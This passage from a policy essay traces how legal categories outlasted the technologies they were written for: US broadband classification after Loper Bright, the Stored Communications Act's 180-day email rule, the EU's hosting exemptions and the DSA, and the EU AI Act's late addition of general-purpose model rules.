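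The change in practice can be exaggerated. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, wrote in 2024 that broadband companies had been outside the common-carrier rules for all but three of the previous 28 years. But the Benton Institute points out that before 2002 most broadband was DSL from phone companies, which the FCC regulated like telephone service. The two accounts differ, as in the original dispute, over whether DSL transmission was itself broadband or just the wire underneath it. Jordan thinks much of the confusion comes from using one name for several products. Dial-up and early cable services included email and web hosting, whereas the FCC's definition of modern broadband covers little besides the connection.

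### The Sixth Circuit's decision

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges now had to find the best reading of a statute themselves, although they could still consider an agency's views. The FCC had adopted its latest order two months earlier. Industry associations challenged it in several courts, and a judicial panel assigned the combined case to the Sixth Circuit, which suspended the order in August.

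The Sixth Circuit first had to decide whether *Brand X* already settled the matter. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court had said that its older decisions upholding specific agency actions still stood. But *Brand X* upheld the 2002 cable ruling, and the Sixth Circuit was reviewing a different order, issued in 2024, so it considered the question afresh.

The court held that broadband is an information service because it offers, at least, a capability to retrieve information. It also noted that Congress had used "information service" elsewhere in the 1996 Act in a way that seemed to include internet providers. Finally, it cited the 1980 decision, in which the FCC had written that an enhanced service "may simply involve subscriber interaction with stored information". When Congress borrows a regulator's concept, the judges wrote, "it brings the old soil with it". The court thus relied partly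 on what the FCC had written about the computer services of 1980 to decide the status of a connection that more than 90% of American households now have.

The ruling's section on mobile broadband shows even more plainly how an old term can constrain a regulator. A 1993 law applies common-carrier rules to mobile services that connect with "the public switched network". The FCC argued that this network now included devices with internet addresses as well as those with phone numbers, because apps such as Skype let people call one from the other. The court replied that the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993, and it found nothing in the statute that let the FCC change that meaning to suit new technology.

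The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Free Press and its allies decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, partly because Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued against similar rules as a lower-court judge. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), published that August, removed the 2024 rules from the federal code and recorded that they had never taken effect. The House committee's staff think the ruling has probably ended the back-and-forth. A later FCC could still try again and hope for a different appeals court, but it could no longer rely on judicial deference.

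States have filled part of the gap. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that California agreed to take $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but told the federal government it did not think it had to stop enforcing its own net neutrality law.

### Whether the line helped the internet grow

The two categories may have lasted partly because many people consider them a success. Oxman's paper, an early statement of this view, gives market forces most of the credit for the internet's growth, but argues that the FCC helped by deciding not to regulate the computer services that ran over phone lines. One of its lessons for the agency was "Do not automatically impose legacy regulations on new technologies".

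Besides deregulation, Oxman credited an affordable phone network that reached almost everyone, and rules that made phone companies let customers plug in their own equipment, such as modems. In 1999 hundreds of companies were able to sell unlimited dial-up access for less than $20 a month, over a phone line that cost about the same, because the FCC still regulated the line.

Blevins accepts that the FCC mattered but thinks writers on both sides emphasize the wrong decisions. In the 1960s and 1970s, phone service was too slow and expensive for computers, and the phone companies' terms of service restricted what customers could do with it. A series of lesser-known proceedings loosened those terms, giving customers the right to attach devices, connect private networks, and share or resell capacity. The FCC adopted the basic and enhanced categories in final form only in 1980, when the industry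 was already growing. Blevins thinks the categories reflected that growth more than they caused it.

The Inquiries did help in another way, according to Blevins. Companies that responded to them documented the phone network's failings publicly for the first time, which put pressure on AT&T. An episode in Oxman's paper supports this. In 1970, while the first inquiry was still under way and ten years before the line was drawn, AT&T cut its minimum charge from three minutes to one after computer companies complained that they sent data in short bursts.

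Blevins has the better argument on timing, at least for the early years. The 1980 rules could still have helped the commercial internet of the 1990s, the period that most interested Oxman. But their success then would be little evidence for or against the present arrangement. In 1980 the FCC left computer services alone and regulated the lines they ran on. Since the Sixth Circuit's decision, a company that sells broadband over its own lines is in the same lightly regulated category as the websites its customers visit.

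### Applying the three tests

The first test is whether the category fits badly, and for broadband it does. Nearly every household has broadband, yet for two decades its classification depended largely on who was running the FCC. Jordan and the Sixth Circuit would both say the law is clear, but they disagree about which category it puts broadband in.

The answer also has little to do with the harms people worry about. Whether a broadband company might slow down a competitor's videos depends on its incentives and on how easily customers can switch, and neither definition mentions these. The subsidy fund is a poor fit too. It helps pay for broadband but gets its money from a fee on phone companies' revenue from interstate and international calls. As that revenue shrank, the fee rose to a record 38.1% at the end of 2025 and was 37.6% in early 2026.

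The categories also pass the second test, because they have persisted long after people knew of the problem. Justice Antonin Scalia called the Act "a model of ambiguity" in 1999, and Copps made his complaint in 2002. Congress had chances to act, and in 2012 it passed a law on emergency communications that referred separately to "the public Internet" and "the public switched network", so legislators could write the newer distinction when they wanted to. At a hearing in March 2026, members of both parties said that the 1996 Act had not kept up (Broadband Breakfast, *Lawmakers Weigh Updates to 1996 Telecom Act at House Hearing*, 2026). According to the House committee's memo for that hearing, Congress has made no comparable reform since 1996.

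The third test, whether the categories persist because of obstacles to change or interests that they created, is much harder to judge, though there is some evidence that they do. The 1996 definitions are embedded in Bell's sense, since they determine who is a common carrier, who must pay into the subsidy fund, and how another part of the Act defines an internet service. Rewriting them would mean reopening all of these questions. The categories also created interests on both sides. From 2002 broadband companies had light rules to protect, and after the 2014 ruling supporters of net neutrality needed the more heavily regulated category to exist.

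The system may also have reduced the pressure for a new law. As long as courts deferred to the FCC, a party that won the presidency could get its preferred policy from the agency without going through Congress. This form of conversion let each side put off a compromise. Free Press, which fought hard for one of the classifications, now writes that the back-and-forth over definitions nearly three decades old "has not been good for anyone".

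But a simpler explanation is that the parties disagree about whether the government should regulate broadband at all. Companies rarely want to be common carriers, and they would have lobbied against it whatever words Congress had chosen in 1996. A Congress starting from scratch might not write these two definitions again, but it might also fail to agree on replacements. The evidence therefore supports some lock-in but doesn't show that it was the main cause.

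Old rules can also survive through neglect. The FCC notice that removed the 2024 rules also deleted several phone rules that another court had struck down about 25 years earlier. Nobody was defending those rules, and they apparently remained only because no one had removed them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FCC classified telecoms services by what they did to the customer's data, not by their use, and it expected people to use a basic service for voice, video or anything else. The case is therefore good evidence that a technical distinction can outlast the technology it came from, but much weaker evidence about whether use-based categories such as hiring or lending will do the same. People will still hire each other after today's AI products are gone, whereas the separation between the phone line and the computer service has largely disappeared from the product that households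 buy.

The misfit also arose differently. Cable companies combined two services that the law had kept apart, and broadband as a whole then had to be classified as one or the other. A general AI system is a single product that people use in many different ways. One court decision could settle the status of broadband but not that of ChatGPT, which may be high-risk when a recruiter uses it but not when a programmer does.

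AI legislators also have more room to adjust. The 1996 Act had only two categories, and opponents fought hard over them because so much depended on the choice. The EU's AI Act lets legislators add to its list of uses and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Technology also changes faster in AI, so the mismatch between the rules and the systems they cover may grow quickly enough to keep reform worthwhile.

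*Loper Bright* concerns how federal courts review federal agencies' actions, so it does not govern how Colorado's courts read the state's AI law, and it has no force in Europe.

The old categories affect AI directly in one place. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes a presidential order directing the FCC to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has also asked for comments on whether state AI laws are preventing companies from providing telecommunications services. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, a group of state attorneys general reply that AI is an information service and the FCC has no authority to regulate it or override state laws on it.

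Harold Feld, a telecoms lawyer, doubts that AI qualifies even as an information service. Such a service has to reach people "via telecommunications", and in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) Feld argues that online applications no longer do, because the broadband that carries them is now classified as an information service itself. The argument is clever but probably too strong. The definition requires only telecommunications, meaning transmission, and data still travels between users and a chatbot even if no company along the way sells a "telecommunications service".

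## Internet privacy and liability laws written for older services

Like broadband, other internet services have outgrown their legal categories. An American privacy law from 1986 still sorts email and online storage by how people used computers then, and a court, rather than Congress, has blocked its worst effect. EU legislators also wrote their liability rules of 2000 for simpler services. In 2022 they kept the old categories but added many new duties.

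### Email as Congress knew it

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 sets out when American investigators can make a company hand over its customers' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), describes how email worked at the time. A sender typed a message into a terminal, which sent it down a phone line to an email company's computer, where it stayed until the recipient dialled in to collect it. If the recipient was not a subscriber, the company could print the message and send it by post.

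Other companies sold computing services, so a hospital or bank could send them its records for processing instead of buying its own machines. Both kinds of provider often kept copies for about three months in case their systems failed.

Congress made each business a legal category. An "electronic communication service" lets people send or receive messages. A "remote computing service", in the definition that Mondaq's *Stored Communications Act Practical Considerations* quotes, offers the public "computer storage or processing services". How well the law protects a customer's material depends on which kind of company holds it and, for email, on how long it has been there. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* contains the rules:

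| What investigators want | What they need under the text |
|---|---|
| An email stored with a communication service for 180 days or less | A search warrant |
| The same email after 180 days | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |
| A file held by a remote computing service, whatever its age | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |

To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For the court order, investigators need specific facts suggesting that the material is relevant to a criminal investigation. Agencies and prosecutors can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge. Investigators can sometimes delay the notice.

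The 180-day limit made sense when companies normally kept copies for three months, because a message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. Even this limited protection was new. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that bank customers could not object when the government obtained the bank's records of their accounts, and the committee worried that the Constitution might not protect stored email either. The Justice Department, the American Civil Liberties Union, AT&T and IBM supported the bill, and the committee approved it unanimously.

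### What webmail changed

Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage and told users they would not need to delete messages. People came to keep years of correspondence on companies' servers, often because it mattered to them. Under the text of the Act, messages lost their warrant protection after 180 days, so an old email from a doctor had less protection than a recent advertisement.

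Webmail also combined two businesses that the 1986 Act treated separately, since the same company now delivered a message and stored it indefinitely. The warrant rule covers email in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to the recipient, or storage for backup. Judges disagreed about whether an opened message left in the account still qualified. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2004 that messages left on a provider's server were backups, but South Carolina's Supreme Court decided in 2012 that opened messages in a Yahoo account were not. Under the South Carolina ruling, investigators might need only a subpoena for a message as soon as its recipient opened it.

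The Act also came to cover private Facebook messages and YouTube videos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015), but its scope still depended largely on the two kinds of provider. Gleicher (2009), in *Neither a Customer Nor a Subscriber Be*, had already described academics as increasingly critical of the 1986 distinctions.

### The Warshak decision

Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold herbal supplements. While investigating the company for fraud, the government obtained about 27,000 of his emails from an internet provider, using a subpoena and a court order but no warrant.

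In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit ruled that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider. The judges compared the provider to a post office or phone company, whose customers keep their privacy even though it could open their letters or listen to their calls. The court held that the Stored Communications Act violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, to the extent that it let the government obtain such emails without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors use Warshak's emails, because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

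The ruling is binding in only four states, but the large email companies began to insist on warrants nationwide. In 2013, a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating older emails differently.

The 180-day rule is an example of drift that a court partly repaired. Its wording stayed the same, but it went from covering a few forgotten copies to covering most of a person's correspondence. The Sixth Circuit accepted what the words meant but refused to let the government rely on them. This was not conversion, because the court did not reinterpret the rule.

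### Amendments that left the rule alone

A House committee approved an update to the Act as early as September 2000 (Stevens, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000 (H.R. 5018)*, 2000), but it did not become law. The best chance came in 2016 with the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for messages of any age. Fortune's *Stalled Email Privacy Bill Advances in Congress* (2016) reported that 315 of the 435 House members had sponsored the bill and that the Judiciary Committee had approved it 28 to 0. The full House then passed it 419 to 0, but it failed in the Senate, where some members tried to attach new surveillance powers. The House passed it again in 2017, but it still did not become law. The House Rules Committee (2018) received similar wording as a proposed amendment the following year.

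Congress passed fourteen statutes amending the same section between 1988 and 2018, according to the list in the U.S. Code. One of them extended the 180-day rule to stored voicemail in 2001. Another, in 2016, added a reference to military courts to the sentence that requires a warrant for newer messages, but left the 180-day limit unchanged. The rule therefore easily meets the second test for lock-in, since legislators knew of the misfit and were already amending the section.

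It is less clear why the rule has lasted. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law through civil cases, opposed a warrant requirement because it can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain search warrants, so it was defending a power that the 1986 Act gave it. But investigators wanted easy access to records long before 1986, so the rule did not create all of their interest in keeping it. *Warshak* probably also reduced the pressure for reform, because most customers now get the protection of a warrant in practice.

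Sponsors from both parties tried again in 2026, endorsed by groups as different as the US Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Senator Ron Wyden complains in *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026) that only an appeals court decision protects people's old emails. The 180-day rule was still in the statute as of June 2026.

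The U.S. House of Representatives' new bill, the *Email Privacy Act* (2026), would delete the rule and require a warrant for contents held by either kind of provider, but it would keep the 1986 names for both. *The Next Generation Privacy Act* (Kerr, 2013) criticised earlier proposals for likewise keeping the structure of the 1986 Act and changing only a few small parts. The complaint is fair, but the names would matter much less once they no longer determined whether a warrant was needed.

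The case is weak evidence about whether courts would fix an AI category that fits badly. The Sixth Circuit could act because the 180-day rule conflicted with a constitutional right. If a recruiter uses a general assistant to rank job applicants, the applicants have no comparable right to have that assistant classed as high-risk. The problem with the rule was also unusually simple, since deleting one number would remove most of it. Nobody has found a similar deletion that would make "intended purpose" suit a product with thousands of uses.

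### Conduits, caches and hosts

The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 dealt with when an internet company is liable for material that other people put online. For example, when someone publishes a defamatory article on a small website, several companies help readers to see it. The Directive sorted these companies by what they do with the article.

The broadband company that carries the article is a "mere conduit" and is not liable as long as it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the contents. A network company that keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery is "caching" and is protected if it meets several conditions, such as promptly removing its copy once it learns that the original is gone. The company that rents server space to the website is "hosting" and is not liable if it does not know that the article is illegal, or if it removes the article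 promptly after finding out. Governments could not make any of these companies monitor everything they carried or stored.

A search engine that links to the article does not clearly belong in any of the three categories. Legislators knew this in 2000 and left the matter for later. Austria gave search engines the protection of a conduit, while Spain treated them much like hosts. In 2010 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Google could count as a host for the advertisements beside its search results if its role was neutral. The court ruled in 2011 that eBay could lose a host's protection if it helped sellers promote their offers.

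Social networks were easier to label, and the court classed one called Netlog as a host in 2012. But the label described only part of what they do. Facebook stores people's posts, as a web host stores pages, but it also ranks them and recommends them to strangers. Under the Directive, it had the same basic duty as a firm renting out server space, which was to remove illegal material it knew about. By the late 2010s, many European politicians worried about how recommendations spread false or hateful posts. Much of that material was legal, so this duty did little about it.

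### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 moved the three exemptions into a new regulation with few changes. It also added duties in tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Examples of added duties |
|---|---|
| All three categories | Name a contact point and explain any limits on what users may post |
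| Hosting services | Let people report illegal material and give reasons for removing posts |
| Online platforms, which are hosts that spread users' material to the public | Handle complaints about removals and label advertisements |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Assess risks to society every year, reduce them, and pay for independent audits |

A platform or search engine counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. The Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. In April 2023 it named the first such services, which were 17 platforms and two search engines, Google Search and Bing.

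This is layering, and the AI Act's added tier for general-purpose models follows the same pattern. Layering let legislators act on social networks without reopening the question of what a host is, but it left some old problems unsolved. For example, the DSA requires large search engines to assess their risks and pay for audits, but it does not settle whether they are conduits, caches or hosts. The DSA's preamble leaves each service to be classified case by case.

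It is hard to say whether the three categories are locked in. Platforms had built their businesses on the hosting exemption and would have fought its removal, which is the kind of interest the third test requires. But the Commission defended the categories on their merits, arguing that they had allowed new services to grow, and digital rights groups also wanted to keep the ban on general monitoring. Legislators with no earlier law to build on in 2022 might well have written similar rules.

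The European case also offers little evidence about the cost of changing AI categories, because the conduit, caching and hosting categories mainly protected companies from liability. A company did not need to build a testing programme or certify a product to qualify as a host. High-risk status under the AI Act requires such work, so companies will have more to lose if the classification changes.

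AI products are also hard to fit into the DSA. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the threshold, but deciding which of ChatGPT's functions the count should cover is much harder than counting its users. ChatGPT also writes its own answers, while the DSA's exemptions cover material that comes from other people.

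### Why the EU acted and Congress did not

The two reforms affected supporters of the old rules differently. A warrant requirement takes a power away from investigators, and adding another tier to the law cannot create that requirement while investigators can still use subpoenas. The DSA kept platforms' liability exemption and added duties. Many platforms disliked these, but they did not have to defend the basis of their business.

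Reform also depended on who could introduce a bill and who could stop it. Any member of Congress can introduce one, and the Email Privacy Act never lacked sponsors, but its opponents only had to stop it in one chamber. In the EU, the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, so reform had to wait until the Commission wanted it. The Commission then had the staff to draft a long regulation and a reason to see it through. It proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and the Parliament and national governments agreed on the text in April 2022.

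National laws gave the Commission much of that reason. A 2017 German law required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts quickly. Austria and France passed similar laws in 2020, although France's constitutional court struck down most of the French one. A company operating across Europe faced different rules in each country, which EU market law exists to prevent. California passed its own warrant law for electronic messages in 2015, but a state cannot bind federal investigators, so this put little pressure on Congress.

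The Directive required scheduled reviews and the 1986 Act did not, but the reviews seem to have done much less than the national laws to bring about reform. The Directive required the Commission to report by July 2003 and every two years after that, and specifically to consider whether search engines needed rules. The Commission published its first report in November 2003, then fell behind schedule, and did not propose the DSA until 17 years after that first report.

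## How the EU AI Act added general-purpose models to a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. The version that the Parliament and the national governments agreed on in December 2023 had a separate chapter on these models and kept the Commission's structure for the rules about uses.

### The product-safety template

EU product-safety law sets requirements according to what a product is for. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain an area. A manufacturer must follow one technical standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. In consumer law, purpose also helps determine whether a product is good enough. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres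 taller than advertised, because the seller had sold it for competitions and it was too tall to enter them.

The Commission applied this approach to software. Under its proposal, a system's intended purpose helped determine whether the system was high-risk, how accurate it had to be and how long the company had to keep its logs. Testing did not have to go beyond what that purpose required. Boine and Rolnick suggest that for a tool that sorts CVs, it might be enough to check for bias against protected groups.

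The original Annex III listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Boine and Rolnick divide the list into 21 uses and judge that 18 involve software that helps decide whether someone gets a critical service or can exercise a right.

They think the list reflects the public debates of the late 2010s. One of the best-known cases was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Bias in such predictions was one of the few concrete harms the Commission described in its white paper of February 2020, which set out the approach the Act later took. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, four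 months after the white paper and ten months before the proposal.

### From an exemption to partial duties

Some researchers noticed the gap almost immediately. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is dated 4 August 2021. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) published their response to the Commission's consultation, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They pointed to GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero, and asked what would happen if a company adapted a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The proposal did not make clear whether the original developer or the adapting company would have to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this before such systems became more dominant in the market. They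 also noted that a personal digital assistant might give people important financial, legal or medical advice without falling into any of the eight areas.

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments negotiate laws, took the next step. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts the compromises. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which Slovenia circulated as chair on 29 November 2021, added an article to clarify that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any duty. Anyone who put one to a regulated use would legally become its provider. An employer that used a general system to rank job applicants would therefore have been responsible for software it had not built, and the developer would have had no duties.

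France took over in January 2022, and its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted the exemption. If someone might use a general-purpose system in a high-risk way, its developer would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security. To make these requirements workable, the text said that for general-purpose systems any reference to the intended purpose "shall be understood as referring to possible use" as a high-risk system.

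The French text also let developers avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

The final Act did not include the French reinterpretation of intended purpose. But the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines interpret the Act with a similar result, counting high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's purpose unless its maker consistently excludes them.

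### The arguments for and against

Ten business associations objected to including general-purpose AI in the Act at all. In a joint statement on 27 September, led by BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, they argued that this would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk products. They also expected it to damage open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

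The associations had some reason to call the duties in the French text impossible. A developer can test a hiring tool for bias or a diagnostic tool for accuracy, but it cannot test a general system for every use a customer might think of. However, the associations' preferred solution left the duties with whoever adapted the system. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, warned that this could shift the burden onto smaller firms. It added that the problem went well beyond language models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold cloud services, such as object detection in images, often without specifying an intended purpose.

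The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It kept the French idea of applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would specify later how the requirements applied, after a detailed impact assessment, according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

By the following spring, ChatGPT had made the subject famous. Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, reported on a brief by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere, with more than 50 signatories. The researchers argued that the law should cover development as well as use, because some harms begin with the original developer's choices, such as the choice of data, and downstream companies cannot fully correct them. They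 also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which was the main danger of an opt-out like the French one. Sarah Myers West, one of the researchers, told Hendrix that discussions about the brief had begun before ChatGPT's launch.

The developer of a general model does not know how customers will use it, and the company that chooses the use often does not know how the developer trained the model. If rules put every duty on one of them, that party will have to provide information it does not have.

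### The compromise of December 2023

In its June 2023 position, the Parliament proposed regulating foundation models instead of general-purpose systems. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The duties would apply before anyone built the model into a product, and the Parliament wrote them into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission.

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to combine the two approaches. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's approach that autumn. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of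 the Council* (2023). The compromise gave general-purpose models their own rules but kept some rules for general-purpose systems. If customers could use a system directly in at least one high-risk way, its provider would have to list those uses in the instructions and meet adapted requirements.

The final Act contains the rules for models but not that duty for systems. Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

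The final definition of a general-purpose model is narrower than the researchers had wanted. They had praised the Council's definition, which covered systems for functions such as image and speech recognition. The Act instead requires a model to display "significant generality", so a service that only detects objects in photographs probably does not qualify.

### Two connected regimes

The Act now has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models:

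| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product | The range of tasks the model can do |
| Who has most of the duties | The provider of the system | The provider of the model |
| Main duties | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content |
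| Extra duties for some | For certain organisations that use the systems, such as public bodies: an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | For models with systemic risk: evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
| Who supervises | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
| When duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

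Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models, such as helping with major cyberattacks or chemical weapons. If a model has no systemic risk and is released under an open-source licence, only the copyright and training-summary duties apply.

If a start-up builds a tool on one of OpenAI's models to rank job applicants, OpenAI must document the model and tell the start-up enough about the model's abilities and limits for the start-up to meet its own obligations. The start-up must then meet the high-risk requirements for the finished tool. This division fits what each company knows fairly well, since each answers mainly for the part it controls. But if a recruiter pastes the same applications into ChatGPT, there is no start-up between OpenAI and the recruiter to meet the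 high-risk requirements.

The chapter on models gives little detail on how companies should comply. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes the voluntary code of practice that supplies it. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

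### The 10^25 presumption

The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk tier if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation with decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.31 by 2.4.

Training takes so many operations because a model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer shows the model a piece of text, the computer calculates the model's prediction, and then it adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely. This happens trillions of times. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

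6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just below the line. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and be just above it.

The threshold applies to the total amount of computation, not its speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days. In practice they would take longer because chips spend some time waiting for data.

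A model that crosses the computation threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from two days before the deal, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks but lets it argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. The draft also lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the higher tier. Legislators chose computation as a stand-in for ability, and whether it is a good one is disputed.

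Spain's draft of 28 November had set the threshold at 10^26. It also presumed that a model had wide market reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. By 6 December the threshold had been lowered to 10^25, and the main classification rule no longer included the business-user test. The number was easy to change at that stage because no company had yet organised its compliance around it.

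### Did the law adapt in time?

In an article published in July 2026, Uuk writes that critics had spotted the draft Act's gap on general-purpose models by August 2021, that the Council worked on it through 2022, and that ChatGPT only made it politically impossible to ignore. Uuk therefore rejects the popular story that ChatGPT took European legislators by surprise and proved their law obsolete, and regards the Act's revision before adoption as a success. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these provisions, so this favourable account is partly a judgment on Uuk's own work.

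The dates mostly support Uuk's account. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems more than six months before ChatGPT, and the Council could hardly have designed its December position in the six days after the launch. But Uuk describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, without mentioning that the treatment was an exemption. The Council first responded to the warnings by relieving developers of responsibility. Later drafts corrected this, so the process adapted, though less steadily than Uuk suggests.

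Boine and Rolnick are more critical, calling the decision to keep the white paper's approach an example of path dependence because systems without an intended purpose already existed when the Commission published its proposal. In their view, adding general systems to a law built around end uses was like "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

The paper is wrong about part of the chronology. It says policymakers realised there was a significant gap after ChatGPT's release and then decided to add provisions, but the French text shows that the work had begun earlier. The paper's image of a square peg in a round hole suits the French text very well, because that text forced general systems into the high-risk rules by giving "intended purpose" a special meaning. The paper was written in 2023, before the final agreement, and its image suits the final chapter on models less well. In that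 chapter, legislators more or less created a separate set of rules for models, with its own trigger, duties and regulator.

The two accounts disagree less when models and systems are considered separately. Uuk is largely right about models, which now have rules designed for them. Boine and Rolnick are still right about general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The Act defines these systems, but whether one is high-risk depends on its purpose, as it does for a tool that only ranks applicants.

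### What survived beneath the new layer

The Slovenian text is better evidence of what legislators knew than the warnings from outside experts. By November 2021 a Council presidency had stated in writing that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, so at least some of the people drafting the law knew that its central concept did not apply to these products. They had two more years to choose another, but the final Act defines intended purpose in the same words as the 2021 proposal. This comes close to meeting the second test for lock-in, that a category persists after its poor fit is known.

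The episode fails the third test because the Act could not yet have created the costs or interests that kept the category in place. Between 2021 and 2023, companies had no compliance files to rewrite, and testing firms had no fees to lose. The business associations defended use-based rules, but companies that sell general software would have wanted to avoid new duties anyway.

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone in these debates wanted to remove the use-based rules. Clarke and colleagues, who warned about general systems in 2021, were "generally very supportive" of the proposal, especially its risk-based approach. The April 2023 researchers wanted rules for development as well as use.

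Boine and Rolnick's claim of path dependence is weaker than a claim of lock-in, and more convincing. Product-safety law gave the Commission a ready-made method, and national authorities already existed to enforce it. When Spain proposed the new AI Office for models, it stressed that the compromise preserved the "well-functioning market surveillance system" for everything else. Existing institutions made it easier to keep the old approach than to design a new one, but those institutions came from laws that predate the AI Act.

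The outcome of the proposals also suggests that adding to the use-based rules was easier than changing them. France's special meaning for "intended purpose" and Spain's duty to list high-risk uses would both have changed how the high-risk rules treated general systems, and neither became law. The separate chapter, which left those rules alone, did become law. This evidence is only suggestive, because negotiators may have dropped the other proposals for unrelated reasons during the 36-hour negotiation.

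The chapter on general-purpose models probably makes the Act's older, use-based categories harder to remove. Model providers must share information partly so that other companies can meet their own obligations under the Act, many of which depend on how a system is used. The December 2023 draft even required a model's documentation to state the tasks that the model "is intended to perform". A legislature that wanted to abolish the use-based categories would now have to revise parts of the chapter on models too, so the categories are more embedded, in Bell's sense, than they were in 2021.

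## Where general systems and agents fit badly in the AI Act

How well the test of intended purpose works for general systems is easiest to see by following one product through the AI Act.

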